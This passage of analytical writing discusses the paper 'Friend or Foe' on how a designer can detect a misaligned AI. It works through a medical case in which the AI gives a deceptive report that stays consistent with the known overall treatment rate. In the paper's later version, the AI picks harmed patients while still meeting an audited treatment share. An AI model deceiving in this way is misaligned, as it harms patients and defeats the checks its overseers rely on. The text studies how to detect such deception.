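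Checking reports against existing data may not be enough either. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. A new medical marker divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and an AI reports how the marker relates to the benefit. In the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, but a misaligned AI reports that the treatment helps nobody in that group and two thirds of the larger one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known overall rate. A doctor who trusts it will treat the 60% of patients whom the treatment harms.

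Their model has no later stage in which the doctor learns from the results. In practice, she could follow the patients she treats. If the report were true, the chance that the treatment would fail in all of ten patients chosen randomly from the larger group would be about 1 in 59,000. A few new observations would refute the false report, even though it is consistent with the old data.

In a later version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the AI chooses which patients to treat and the designer fixes only the share of patients treated, which is easy to audit. If the designer sets the share at 40% and the AI can identify who would benefit, an aligned AI treats exactly those patients. A misaligned AI can treat the same number of patients but choose only those the treatment harms. Both meet the fixed rate, so the designer has to look at the patients' outcomes to tell the two AIs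 apart.
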